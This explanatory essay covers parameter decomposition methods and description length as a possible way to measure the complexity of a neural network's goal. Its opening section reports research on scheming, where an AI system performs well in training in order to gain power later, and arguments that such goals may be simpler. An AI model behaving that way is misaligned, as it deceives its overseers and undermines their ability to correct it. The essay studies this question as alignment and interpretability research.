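# Parameter decomposition and the description length of a network's goal

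## Why researchers want the complexity of a goal by itself

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for splitting a trained neural network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few parts needed for any one input. The weights, also called parameters, are the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and training adjusts them step by step until the outputs score well. Researchers developed parameter decomposition for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a network's weights implement. The methods draw on the minimum description length principle, a rule from statistics for choosing the explanation of some data that takes the fewest bits to write down. Together, these ideas suggest that each part of a network could have a description length in bits, including whatever part holds the network's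 goal.

Researchers want to measure a goal's complexity by itself because of a debate about which goals training produces. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined whether advanced AI systems might scheme, meaning perform well in training in order to gain power later. He put the probability at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with baseline methods. One argument he weighs is that a very wide range of goals would give a system a motive to scheme, while few would lead it to want what its developers specified. If training favours simple goals, the simplest of the many goals that motivate scheming may well be simpler than the one the developers intended.

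This argument assumes that a goal has a complexity of its own, separate from the abilities of the network that pursues it. In *Simplicity arguments*, the part of the report on this topic, Carlsmith finds this assumption in a 2022 analysis by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger approximated the complexity of a network's algorithm as the sum of the complexities of its world model (what the network knows), its optimisation procedure (how it works out which actions serve an aim) and its goal. He gave every kind of system he compared the same world model and optimisation procedure, so any difference in complexity had to come from the goal. A more recent post, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, similarly suggests that general motives such as scheming or reward-seeking might have an advantage because they can produce well-rewarded behaviour in every context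 while taking fewer parameters to represent. The post adds that people who invoke simplicity here usually mean the simplicity of the goal alone, without the other weights used to pursue it. Neither text measures the complexity of a goal in an actual network.

### Parameters or program length

Hubinger defines the complexity of the algorithm that a network's weights implement as the length of the code needed to write it in a language such as Python. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity". It is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then halts.

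Program length has two known defects. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string, and the length depends on the programming language. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, answers the second objection with the standard reply, the invariance theorem. It states that for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of a string's shortest programs differ by at most a constant that does not grow with the string. This constant matters little for long strings but can matter a lot for short ones, and a goal is probably short. If a change of language can shift a program's length by up to 1,000 bits, and two goals differ by 20 bits, the choice of language could reverse their order.

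Carlsmith prefers a measure he calls "parameter simplicity", which is roughly the number of parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm. This measure does not require rewriting the algorithm in an arbitrary language. It also refers to a resource that is limited in training, since parameters that one part of the network does not need can be used elsewhere to raise the score. This second reason is especially important for goals. People often explain a bias towards simplicity by saying that simple patterns tend to be true of the world, but Carlsmith notes that this explanation transfers badly to goals, because (some forms of moral realism aside) there is no true goal for the network to discover. Freeing parameters is useful whether or not there is a true goal.

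He leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity. If a single weight takes part in hundreds of computations, "the number of parameters that encode the goal" has no obvious meaning. Parameter decomposition is interesting here mainly because it might give that phrase a meaning.

### Codes and two-part descriptions

The description length of an item is the number of bits needed to write it down under a given code. A code assigns each item a string of 0s and 1s from which a receiver can recover the item. For example, four items can be assigned the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, which are two bits each. Since k bits can distinguish 2^k items, picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, rounded up. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, and picking one out of a million takes 20.

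A sender can save bits by giving more common items shorter strings. The best length for an item with probability P is −log₂ P bits. Four items with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 get strings of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which average 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all the strings were the same length. But a short string for one item forces longer strings on the rest. For the receiver to tell where each string ends without separators, the quantities 2^(−length) must sum to no more than 1. Because of this limit, called the Kraft inequality, every set of code lengths corresponds to a set of probabilities, and vice versa.

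Sender and receiver have to agree on the code before they see the item. Otherwise, as Grünwald points out, someone who has already seen a sequence can design a code that writes it as the single digit 1. Arguments about goals can go wrong in a related way if someone defines a goal's description length as −log₂ P, where P is the probability that training produces that goal. "Training favours simple goals" would then be true by definition and would predict nothing. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and sets it aside. A substantive argument needs a code chosen for reasons other than how likely training is to produce each goal.

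The minimum description length principle applies codes to whole explanations. In its oldest form, the two-part code, the sender first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with the hypothesis's help. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L stands for length in bits and the bar means "given". Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line has few coefficients to write down but leaves large errors, and the errors take bits to describe. A curve that passes through every point leaves no errors and needs a long list of coefficients. The sum is smallest somewhere in between.

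*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes the same code for neural networks as a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the inputs, such as images, but only Alice has the correct labels. She sends a set of weights θ, which takes L(θ) bits, and then the labels, which take −log₂ Q_θ(labels | inputs) bits. Q_θ is the probability that the network with those weights gives to the correct labels. Alice chooses the weights that minimize the total number of bits.

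The network's own probabilities determine how many bits the labels take, but the number of bits for the weights depends on the choice of code. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so the procedure is in danger of becoming arbitrary. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also notes the considerable freedom in specifying a two-part code. It proves that "universal" codes exist, whose shortest totals all agree up to an additive constant, but that constant could be larger than the difference between two short descriptions. Rounding also matters for neural networks. Alice cannot send a real number in full, so she has to round each weight to some precision, and Yang and colleagues observe that this choice affects the trade-off. A million weights take 16 million bits at 16 bits each and 8 million at 8 bits each, even if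 the network behaves the same way in both cases, so any figure for a goal's complexity depends on the precision chosen.

The prequential code avoids sending the weights. Alice sends the labels in blocks and encodes each block with a network trained on the earlier ones. Bob repeats the same training, so he finishes with the same weights as Alice. The message is longer than if the final network had encoded all the labels, and Yang and colleagues use the excess, which they call the regret, as a stand-in for the complexity of the model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of labelled images, the regret's correlation with the networks' generalisation error was above 0.9. The regret can therefore estimate the complexity of the whole network, but not of a goal by itself, because every bit of the message encodes a label and no part of the message corresponds to a particular group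 of weights.

For goals, the more useful quantity is conditional description length, which is the number of bits needed to describe one thing to a receiver who already has a description of another, as in the term L(D | H) above. For example, spelling out a nine-letter word takes about 42 bits if all 26 letters are equally likely. If the sender and receiver already share a list of 1,024 words that includes it, the sender can give its position in the list instead, which takes 10 bits. Describing the list would take many more bits, but they don't count toward the word's conditional description length because the receiver already has the list.

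A network's knowledge corresponds to the list. A capable system needs some concept of honesty to understand people, whatever it pursues, so the bits that describe the concept count toward the world model. Carlsmith therefore follows Hubinger and co-authors in holding that the relevant quantity is a goal's complexity given a good world model, and he thinks it may be very small. If the goal were described first, those bits would count toward the goal instead.

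### Weights, rank and superposition

Measuring the complexity of one part of a network requires some idea of what the parts are. Most of a network's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix and usually passes the result through a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list after a function like the ReLU is a neuron.

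The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A rank-one matrix is the product of a column u and a row v. Multiplying an input by this matrix takes the input's dot product with v, the read direction, and scales u, the write direction, by the result. With u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), the matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and every output is a multiple of (1, 2). A low-rank matrix can be described with few numbers. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but if its rank is one, 2,000 numbers are enough to specify it.

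A network often doesn't have a separate neuron for each thing it represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied why, using very small networks. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, and treat each feature as a direction in the space of activations. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

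Superposition causes interference between features. In a regular pentagon with directions of length one, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a value of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two features. A small negative offset cancels the 0.31, and the ReLU then removes the negative values. Recovery works as long as only one feature is active at a time. When two features that are not neighbours are active together, each has a value of only 0.19 before the offset, while the inactive feature between them has a value of 0.62. The arrangement is useful only because such coincidences are rare. These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the detail carries over to real ones.

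Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, study the weights of the same toy model. The matrix that squeezes five numbers into two has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction that stores one feature. They write this matrix as a sum of five rank-one matrices, each of which keeps one column and has zeros everywhere else. When a single feature is active, replacing the full matrix with the one for that feature hardly changes the output. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, cannot find these five pieces. A matrix with two rows has rank at most two, so the method returns at most two pieces. A network can evidently contain more mechanisms than the rank of its matrices, where a mechanism is a part of the learned computation that the network uses on some inputs and not on others.

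Counting neurons goes wrong for a similar reason. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to approximate 100 separate functions, and a count of half a neuron per function doesn't show which weights serve which function. They note that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network can be perfectly accurate, but it is needlessly long and its units mix unrelated jobs. Layers are no better as a unit, because the weights of a single mechanism, such as one that stores the fact that the sky is blue, may be scattered over many neurons in several layers. Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space, a list with one entry for every weight in the network, still implements the fact.

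Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means fully or partly removing a component and seeing whether the output changes. If the vector holds the fact about the sky, removing it should change the network's output on inputs that require the fact and on no others.

To measure a goal's complexity, a method would first have to divide the weights into parts that follow mechanisms across neurons and layers. It would then have to assign each part a description length in bits, under a code fixed beforehand. For the argument about scheming, that length should be conditional on the world model. The method would also need a way to identify which part is the goal. Ablation can show which inputs a part is needed for, but not whether the part is a goal or a capability. If goal-directedness in networks is as "messy" as Carlsmith allows it may be, there may be no single part that represents the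 goal.

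## Attribution-based parameter decomposition and its count of bits

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into parameter components and in principle assigns each a number of bits. These components are vectors in parameter space intended to match the network's mechanisms. They should add up to the weights (faithfulness), only a few should be needed at a time (minimality), and each should involve as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity).

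None of these requirements is enough by itself. If the full weight vector is the only component, the sum is correct and no input needs more than one component, but that component is as complicated as the whole network. Splitting the weights into millions of components with one non-zero entry each makes every component very simple, but most inputs would need a huge number of them.

### Training the components

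Training starts with C components filled with random numbers and adjusts them to reduce three losses, one for each requirement. The target network does not change.

To compute the faithfulness loss, the method adds the components' entries for each weight, subtracts the total from the target network's weight and squares the difference. If the weight is 3 and three components have the entries 5, −2.5 and 0, the total is 2.5 and the squared error is 0.25. A component's entry can be larger than the weight or have the opposite sign. Forbidding this would favour components that line up with individual weights or neurons, but a network's mechanisms need not line up with either.

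Minimality requires knowing which components matter on a given input. One could remove components in every possible combination and rerun the network each time, but 100 components would take 2^100 runs. The method uses gradients instead. The gradient of an output with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes as the weight changes. Multiplying each weight's gradient by the component's entry for that weight, and adding up the products, gives an estimate of how much the output would change if the component were absent. The component's attribution combines these estimates over all d outputs:

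A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_w (∂f_o/∂w) · P_c,w )² ]

Here x is the input, f_o is output number o, w runs over all the weights, and P_c,w is the entry of component c for weight w. Squaring stops positive and negative effects on different outputs from cancelling out.

A gradient only describes the effect of small changes, but removing a component can be a large change. Suppose a neuron receives 2 − 5 = −3, with the −5 coming from one component. The ReLU turns −3 into 0, and a slight change to the weights leaves it at 0, so the component's attribution through this neuron is zero. But without the component, the neuron would output 2. Braun and colleagues expect similar errors in attention, which sets how much a language model draws on each earlier word. If nearly all the attention is already on one word, a small change to the weights has almost no effect, even though the mechanism that put it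 there may be essential.

The method next keeps the components with the largest attributions across a whole batch of inputs and drops the rest. With k = 1.28 and a batch of 2,048 inputs, it keeps the 2,621 largest attributions, so one input may use three components and another none. For each input, it adds up the kept components, runs the network again with only those weights, and compares the output with the target's. The difference is the minimality loss. Reducing it makes the active components account for more of the output on that input, which tends to raise their attributions on similar inputs later. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also required the activations inside the network to match, since the components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

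The minimality loss measures how badly a limited number of components reproduces the output. Despite its name, it doesn't count the components, because the researcher fixes their average number by choosing k.

A few components can reproduce a network's output without being the network's own mechanisms. In an example from Braun and colleagues, the first C − 1 components are unrelated networks, each an expert on one task, and the last component is the target's weights minus all of the others. The components add up to the target exactly, and a single expert is enough on any input, but none of the experts reflects how the target works. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues count components as inactive only if ablating them, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged. This presupposes parameter linearity, the assumption that mechanisms add up in weight space.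 Checking every combination is infeasible, so the method uses attributions to approximate the condition.

### Rank and its substitute

Braun and colleagues measure a component's simplicity by its rank, summed over all the weight matrices it spans. Training can't reduce rank directly, because rank changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient. The method uses singular values instead. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices with mutually perpendicular read directions and mutually perpendicular write directions. The singular values are the strengths of these rank-one matrices, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

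The simplicity loss raises each singular value of the active components to a power p and adds up the results, which gives a version of the Schatten norm. If p is close to zero, every non-zero singular value contributes about 1, so the sum is close to the rank. Braun and colleagues used p = 0.9 in most experiments and p = 1 in the others. At p = 0.9, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2, while a rank-one matrix of the same overall size, with singular values 1.41 and 0, has a penalty of 1.37. The loss therefore encourages each component to concentrate its strength in a few directions.

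Training can also lower the penalty by making components smaller. Halving every singular value reduces the penalty by 46% without changing the rank. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* shows this effect in a network that returns its input. When the minimality loss had little weight, training spread the map thinly over all the components. Each component still had high rank, but its singular values were so small that the penalty was low. Dividing the penalty by a measure of the component's overall size removed the benefit of shrinking components. The active components then had visibly low rank, although a few of them together still reproduced the output badly.

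The full loss is the sum

L = L_faithfulness + β · L_minimality + α · L_simplicity

where the researcher sets β and α by hand.

### The cost of one input

Braun and colleagues derive these losses from an idealised description length. Suppose that a sender and a receiver already share the components, and the sender describes how the network processed one input by sending the components' attributions, each to a precision of α bits. Sending all C attributions takes αC bits. If most of them are zero, it takes fewer bits to list only the active components, with log₂ C bits to identify each one and α bits for its attribution. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per attribution, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of ten active components takes 10 × 18 = 180 bits. The list of active components is shorter than the full list unless more than 455 components are active.

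This calculation assumes that every component has rank one and lies in a single matrix. Braun and colleagues treat a component of higher rank as a bundle of rank-one pieces that share one name but have an attribution each. The cost of an input is then

L(x) = Σ [ log₂ C + α · rank(P_c) ]

where the sum runs over the components active on that input, and rank(P_c) is the component's total rank over all the matrices. This is a conditional description length. The receiver already has the components, so the formula leaves out the bits needed to write the components down.

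The first term increases with the number of active components and corresponds to the minimality loss. The second increases with their total rank and corresponds to the simplicity loss. The minimality loss is a mismatch between outputs and the simplicity loss is a sum of powers of singular values, so neither is a number of bits. In the experiments, the coefficient α ranged from 0.7 to 20, and these values have no direct interpretation as bits of precision.

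Choosing k also fixes part of the bit count in advance. In one experiment, Braun and colleagues used 130 components and k = 1.28, so identifying the active components takes 1.28 × log₂ 130, or about 9 bits per input on average, whatever the network is doing.

### When two components should merge

The formula gives a rule for dividing a network into components. For example, if C = 1,024 and α = 8, naming a component takes 10 bits and each unit of rank takes 8. Two rank-one pieces of the network can be either separate components or a single component of rank two.

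| | Both pieces in use | Only one in use |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank-one components | 36 bits | 18 bits |
| One rank-two component | 26 bits | 26 bits |

Merging saves one name, or 10 bits, whenever the network uses both pieces. When it uses only one, the merged component costs 8 bits more, because the message has to include an attribution for the idle piece as well. Let f_both be the fraction of inputs on which both pieces are in use and f_one the fraction on which exactly one is. With C held fixed, the average cost of separate components is

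f_both · (2 log₂ C + 2α) + f_one · (log₂ C + α)

and the average cost of the merged component is

(f_both + f_one) · (log₂ C + 2α).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves f_both · log₂ C − f_one · α. Merging therefore pays when

log₂ C · f_both > α · f_one.

For example, if both pieces are used on 100 inputs out of 1,000 and only one is used on another 50, separate components need 4,500 bits in total and a merged one needs 3,900. If both are used on 50 inputs and only one on another 100, separate components need 3,600 bits and a merged one needs 3,900. Merging saves bits when the inputs that use both pieces make up more than α / (α + log₂ C) of the inputs that use either, which is 44% here.

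The same logic applies to components of unequal rank, and a large component can absorb a small one. Suppose one component has rank 100 and is active on every input, while a rank-one component is active on half of them. They take 810 + 9 = 819 bits on an average input if kept separate, and 818 if merged. Merging adds 4 bits on average, because the small component is now also counted when it is idle, but it saves 5 by dropping that component's name. If a goal took up little rank and the network used it alongside some large, constantly active mechanism, this formula could give a bit count for the pair but none for the goal alone.

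The number α sets how finely the method divides the network. At α = 0, rank adds no bits, so merging any two components that are ever active together saves bits. Merging two that are never active together would leave the count unchanged if C stayed fixed, but each merger also reduces C and makes every remaining name slightly shorter. The minimum is a single component, the target's full weight vector, whose name takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. As α grows without limit, even rare separate use keeps two pieces apart, and Braun and colleagues conclude that every component ends up with rank one. However, if two pieces are never used separately, f_one is zero and merging them saves bits at any finite α.

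In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan (2025) raised the case of a car's steering wheel and speedometer with Sharkey, one of the method's developers. Both are in use whenever someone is driving, so the formula would merge them, although people consider them separate mechanisms. Sharkey agreed that telling mechanisms apart requires inputs that use one without the other, such as a mechanic's test of the speedometer alone. The number of bits counted for a component therefore depends on the inputs as well as on the network.

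Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) kept the merge rule but not the method. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they made the rule an explicit step that groups rank-one pieces into components by minimum description length. They seldom used it when analysing a small language model, because the pieces were usually interpretable without it.

### Why charge for rank?

The weakest part of the derivation is that it counts α bits for every unit of rank. Semendinger, in *All of Alex Semendinger's Comments + Replies*, asked why a component of rank two should need two attributions. A component's attribution is a single number whatever its rank, so the merged component in the table should take 10 + 8 = 18 bits instead of 26. Lucius Bushnaq, another of the developers, replied that the idea was to encode each rank-one piece separately. He conceded that this part of the math was still unsatisfying,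 because it isn't clear why the receiver would need the separate numbers.

The objection is serious because only the rank term in the formula penalizes merging. If every component took log₂ C + α bits regardless of rank, merging two would save 18 bits whenever both were in use and add none when only one was. The decomposition with the shortest description would then always be the whole network as a single component. A penalty on rank may still be a sensible way to look for simple parts, but it would be an extra assumption about what counts as simple that doesn't follow from the code.

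Rank also depends on how a network arranges a computation across its layers. A mechanism with one unit of rank in a single matrix takes 18 bits to describe at the rates above, while one that does essentially the same thing with one unit in each of three matrices takes 34. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and would prefer a measure that ignored the layout. The current formula could assign different numbers of bits to the same goal in two networks.

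Filan asked why the minimum description length principle doesn't settle choices such as k, as it can settle how many coefficients to use when fitting a curve. Sharkey answered that some quantities, such as the acceptable error in the output, have to be held constant before one can ask how short the rest of the description can be. He expected a range of trade-offs and doubted that there would be a single best decomposition.

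### Results on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks for which they thought they knew the right decomposition. They began with the network that stores five features in two dimensions, where the right components are the five single-column matrices. They also used a larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions. In both networks, each feature was present 5% of the time.

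The method recovered the expected components in both networks. To measure the match, Braun and colleagues compared each column of the target's weight matrix with the closest column in any component. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.998 in the small network and 0.996 in the larger one. The lengths matched less well, with the components' columns on average 0.89 times as long as the target's in the small network and 0.94 times in the larger one.

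Despite this shrinkage, the components still added up to the target, because the remainder was spread over other components, each of which contained small amounts of mechanisms that weren't its own. Braun and colleagues suspect this happens because reproducing the output conflicts with keeping the Schatten norm low. These leaks matter for the count of bits because the formula defines any component with a non-zero attribution as active, so even a slight leak would add all the bits needed for a name and an attribution. In practice, the top-k cutoff leaves the leaks uncounted by treating small attributions as zero.

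The next network was the one that approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each of its 100 inputs was a number between −1 and 1, present 1% of the time, and the network had to return x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A direct connection from input to output carried x, so the neurons had to compute the 100 ReLU functions. A simple solution would use one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50 functions. The trained network did better by using several neurons for each function, though Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, attribute the advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs.

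The method started with 130 components, to allow for some falling out of use during training. It learned components that each computed one of the 100 functions, using largely the same neurons as the target did for that function. Braun and colleagues then repeatedly removed a random half of the components. The output usually changed only slightly when the components responsible for the current inputs were kept, but removing those components caused large errors. This is better evidence than matching the weights, because it directly tests whether components that seem inactive can be removed in random combinations.

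Some components failed the test because they also partly computed a second function, so removing them did damage whenever that function's input was present. At k = 1.28, most batches had more active components than inputs to process, and the method spread some functions over several components. At k = 1, it spread fewer functions, but more components fully computed two functions. Braun and colleagues suspect that the top-k procedure causes the mixing.

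Two inputs that are each present 1% of the time, independently, occur together on 0.01% of examples and apart on 1.98%. With 130 components, naming one takes about 7 bits, so under the merge rule, merging the functions for these two inputs would shorten the description only if α were below 0.04 bits. The formula therefore keeps them separate at any plausible precision, so the mixed components must come from the losses that replace the formula in training.

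A third network performed the same task with its neurons split between two layers, 25 in each. The method found components that spanned both layers, but more of them computed two functions. Forcing each component to have rank one within each matrix prevented this and nearly eliminated the spreading of single functions over several components. The constraint works because each function in this network needs only rank one in each matrix. In a network whose mechanisms are unknown, the constraint would rule out any mechanism that needs a higher rank.

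Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand, so they knew its correct decomposition. Four groups of ten neurons each computed a different curve, and a separate switch turned each curve on. In the best of many runs, each component mostly matched one curve, but some weights were in the wrong component. Minor changes to the settings produced very different results.

### Sensitivity and scale

That sensitivity affected the other experiments too. The results depended strongly on the coefficients of the losses and somewhat less on k, while the learning rate and the number of training steps mattered little. The method worked on the network with five features only after Braun and colleagues changed how they computed the attributions, a change that didn't help elsewhere. For the network with 40 features, they used k = 1, even though an average input contained two features. Sharkey told Filan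 that the team could find suitable values of k because they knew which mechanisms the method was supposed to return. Nobody knows this for a network trained on real data, least of all for the mechanisms behind its goal.

The method also takes a lot of memory and compute, because every component has as many entries as the network has weights. For a network with a million weights, 1,000 components contain a billion numbers. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced the method's successor in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They report that the original method worked poorly on networks of more than two layers, and that it failed on the superposition network once they inserted a matrix in the middle that left the activations unchanged.

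Bushnaq and colleagues also concluded that the original analysis of the 100-function network was partly wrong. Attribution-based decomposition had split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 components, roughly one for each function. The newer method treated the whole matrix as a single component of rank 50 that was used on every input. They consider the newer result more accurate and attribute the earlier one to a badly chosen k.

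If a component's name takes 10 bits and each unit of rank takes 8, the earlier decomposition needs 26 bits for an input with one active function, because it uses a single component with one unit of rank in each of the two matrices. For the same network and input, the newer decomposition needs 428 bits: 18 for a rank-one component leading into the neurons and 410 for a rank-50 component leading out. Three of the earlier decomposition's five original authors now reject it, even though its description is much shorter.

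## Stochastic and adversarial decomposition: testing components by removing them

A decomposition can describe a network briefly but inaccurately, so it needs a test other than its length. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which uses ablation as that test. At every training step, the method removes random amounts of the supposedly unneeded parts and adjusts the parts to reduce any resulting change in the network's output.

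The attribution-based method's memory use, sensitivity to k and unreliable gradient attributions prompted the change. Keeping only the top-ranked components made the attribution errors worse, because a wrong attribution selected the wrong component and training then shaped it to perform another component's function.

### Random masks

The new method saves memory by splitting each weight matrix W into subcomponents of rank one:

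W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Here V_c is the read direction of subcomponent c and U_c is its write direction. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, storing 1,000 subcomponents this way takes two million numbers, whereas storing each as a full matrix would take a billion. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can find five mechanisms in a matrix of rank two. A mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several matrices appears as several subcomponents, which someone has to group afterwards.

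For every input, each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, the subcomponent should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and if g is 1, it has to stay. Measuring g directly would mean trying far too many combinations, so a small auxiliary network learns to predict it. In the 2025 version, each subcomponent has its own tiny predictor that receives only the dot product of the layer's input with the subcomponent's read direction.

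The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask therefore lies somewhere between g and 1. With r = 0.2, subcomponents with importances of 1, 0.5 and 0 get masks of 1, 0.6 and 0.2. An importance of 0.95 means that removing up to 5% of the subcomponent should do no harm.

Ideally, the masked network would match the original for every possible choice of the random numbers. There are infinitely many choices, so the method draws some at random, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per training step was enough. The difference between the masked and original outputs is the stochastic reconstruction loss. A second version of this loss masks one matrix at a time, which makes the training signal less noisy. The faithfulness loss is unchanged.

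These three losses would all be low if every importance were 1, since the method would then never remove anything. A fourth loss, importance minimality, prevents this by penalizing the sum of g^p over all subcomponents, where g is a subcomponent's importance and p is a positive power. Splitting a needed subcomponent in half raises its contribution to the sum from about 1 to about 2, because the output depends on both halves and each has an importance near 1.

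The researcher no longer has to guess k, the number of components an average input needs. They still have to set the coefficient of the minimality loss by hand, but the results are less sensitive to it than they were to k. The method also avoids the shrinkage that affected the earlier components, because it penalizes the importances, not the size of the weights.

### Why every mix has to work

A simpler test would remove all the unneeded parts at once and check the output. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 paper uses a counterexample to show why this is too weak. In the counterexample, each training input has its own low-rank component that produces the original network's output on that input. The component has an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. As in the earlier example of unrelated expert networks, a last component makes up the difference between the sum of the other components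 and the original weights. It has an importance of 0 on every input.

Each input then needs only one component, and with a million inputs, naming that component takes just 20 bits. But the decomposition is a lookup table of the training data. Someone could build it without examining the inside of the network, and it would fail on any new input. It also couldn't contain a goal component, because no component is used on more than one input.

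The lookup table passes when all the unneeded components are absent, since the one made for the current input remains. It also passes when they are all present, because the components then sum to the original network. It fails in almost every case in between, because components made for other inputs interfere with the one for the current input when they are present at random strengths. Random masks test these intermediate cases, so they rule the lookup table out.

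Requiring every mix to work also makes it possible to combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one sentence, and another set explains it on a second. If unneeded components never interfere, the two sets together still give the right output on both. Without this property, a component that seemed to hold a goal on one input might behave differently once the components for other inputs were restored.

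The requirement can lengthen the description of a single input. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as needed.

### Toy networks

The new method recovered the expected columns almost perfectly, both on the network that stores five features in two dimensions and on the one that stores 40 in ten. Bushnaq and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 1.000 for both networks. The learned columns were 0.99 and 1.01 times as long as the target's, compared with 0.89 and 0.94 for the attribution-based method.

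They also tried both networks with an extra matrix in the middle that leaves the activations unchanged, the case where the earlier method failed. In the smaller network, stochastic decomposition found five subcomponents for the features and two for the extra matrix, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. The other subcomponents available for each matrix shrank to almost nothing.

The network uses both subcomponents of the extra matrix on nearly every input. Many other pairs of rank-one matrices would add up to the same matrix, and the losses don't favor any one pair. Bushnaq and colleagues note the same freedom in the 50 subcomponents of the output matrix in the 100-function network. A commenter on their post about their 2026 paper expected trouble whenever many circuits in one layer are in use at every position of every text. A goal that influenced everything a network did would be one such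 case.

The method also worked on a deeper network, with 51 neurons spread over three layers, that computed 102 functions. It found one component per function, each spanning all three layers, and a single component of rank 51 for the output matrices. But the results for the multi-layer networks varied with the random starting point.

The coefficient of the minimality loss affected how many parts the method found. Several subcomponents responded to the same function when it was too low, and when it was too high, the importances fell well below 1 and the rank-50 output matrix broke into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced much of this splitting to a technical flaw that allowed masks to become negative. In theory, any coefficient above zero would give the right answer under three conditions that real networks don't meet: the training signal has no noise, the numbers have unlimited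 precision, and unneeded mechanisms have no influence on the output.

### First applications to transformers

Language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each attention layer, query and key matrices determine how much each position draws on the earlier ones, and a value matrix determines what it copies from them. The same word can matter at one position and not at another, so a predictor that receives only one position's activations may predict the wrong importance. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) therefore let the predictor use information from other positions too.

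The first experiment used a two-layer network trained on a copying task. A special token appears once at a random place in a sequence and again at the end, and the network has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. To do this, the network first has to record, at the position after the special token, that the special token came just before. At the final position, it then has to find that record and copy the token there.

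The decomposition matched this account. The query, key and value matrices of the first layer each needed one subcomponent, as did the query and key matrices of the second. The second layer's value matrix needed 11 subcomponents in total and used about five on an average input. Christensen and Smith attribute the larger number to the need to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

The internal match was less close for attention patterns in the first layer, as measured by KL divergence. This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode items from one probability distribution with a code designed for another, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. (Researchers usually compute it with natural logarithms, which makes one unit about 1.44 bits.) The divergence between the original and decomposed networks was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second, but their outputs were still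 almost identical.

Christensen and Smith also applied the method to GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Of the 96 subcomponents in the decomposition, two in the first layer were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and another was active only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of these subcomponents in the original model made it much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer.

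The figure of 96 is hard to interpret as a measure of complexity. An attention layer with no active query or key subcomponents still attends to every position equally, so a count of zero doesn't mean the layer does nothing. The subcomponents could also learn a new, smaller circuit, because two sentences leave most of the model unused. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only a random subset of the layers at a time, but they also trained on a loss computed with each mask equal to its subcomponent's importance. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid that loss because a decomposition can score almost perfectly on it without capturing the network's own computation.

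### Adversarial masks

Random masks measure the average damage from removal, which can be far less than the worst case. For example, a network might have 100 pairs of unneeded subcomponents, where one member of each pair adds 1 to an output and the other subtracts 1. With random masks, the errors from different pairs mostly cancel, and the total error is typically around 4. Removing every subcomponent that subtracts while keeping every one that adds gives an error of 100, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

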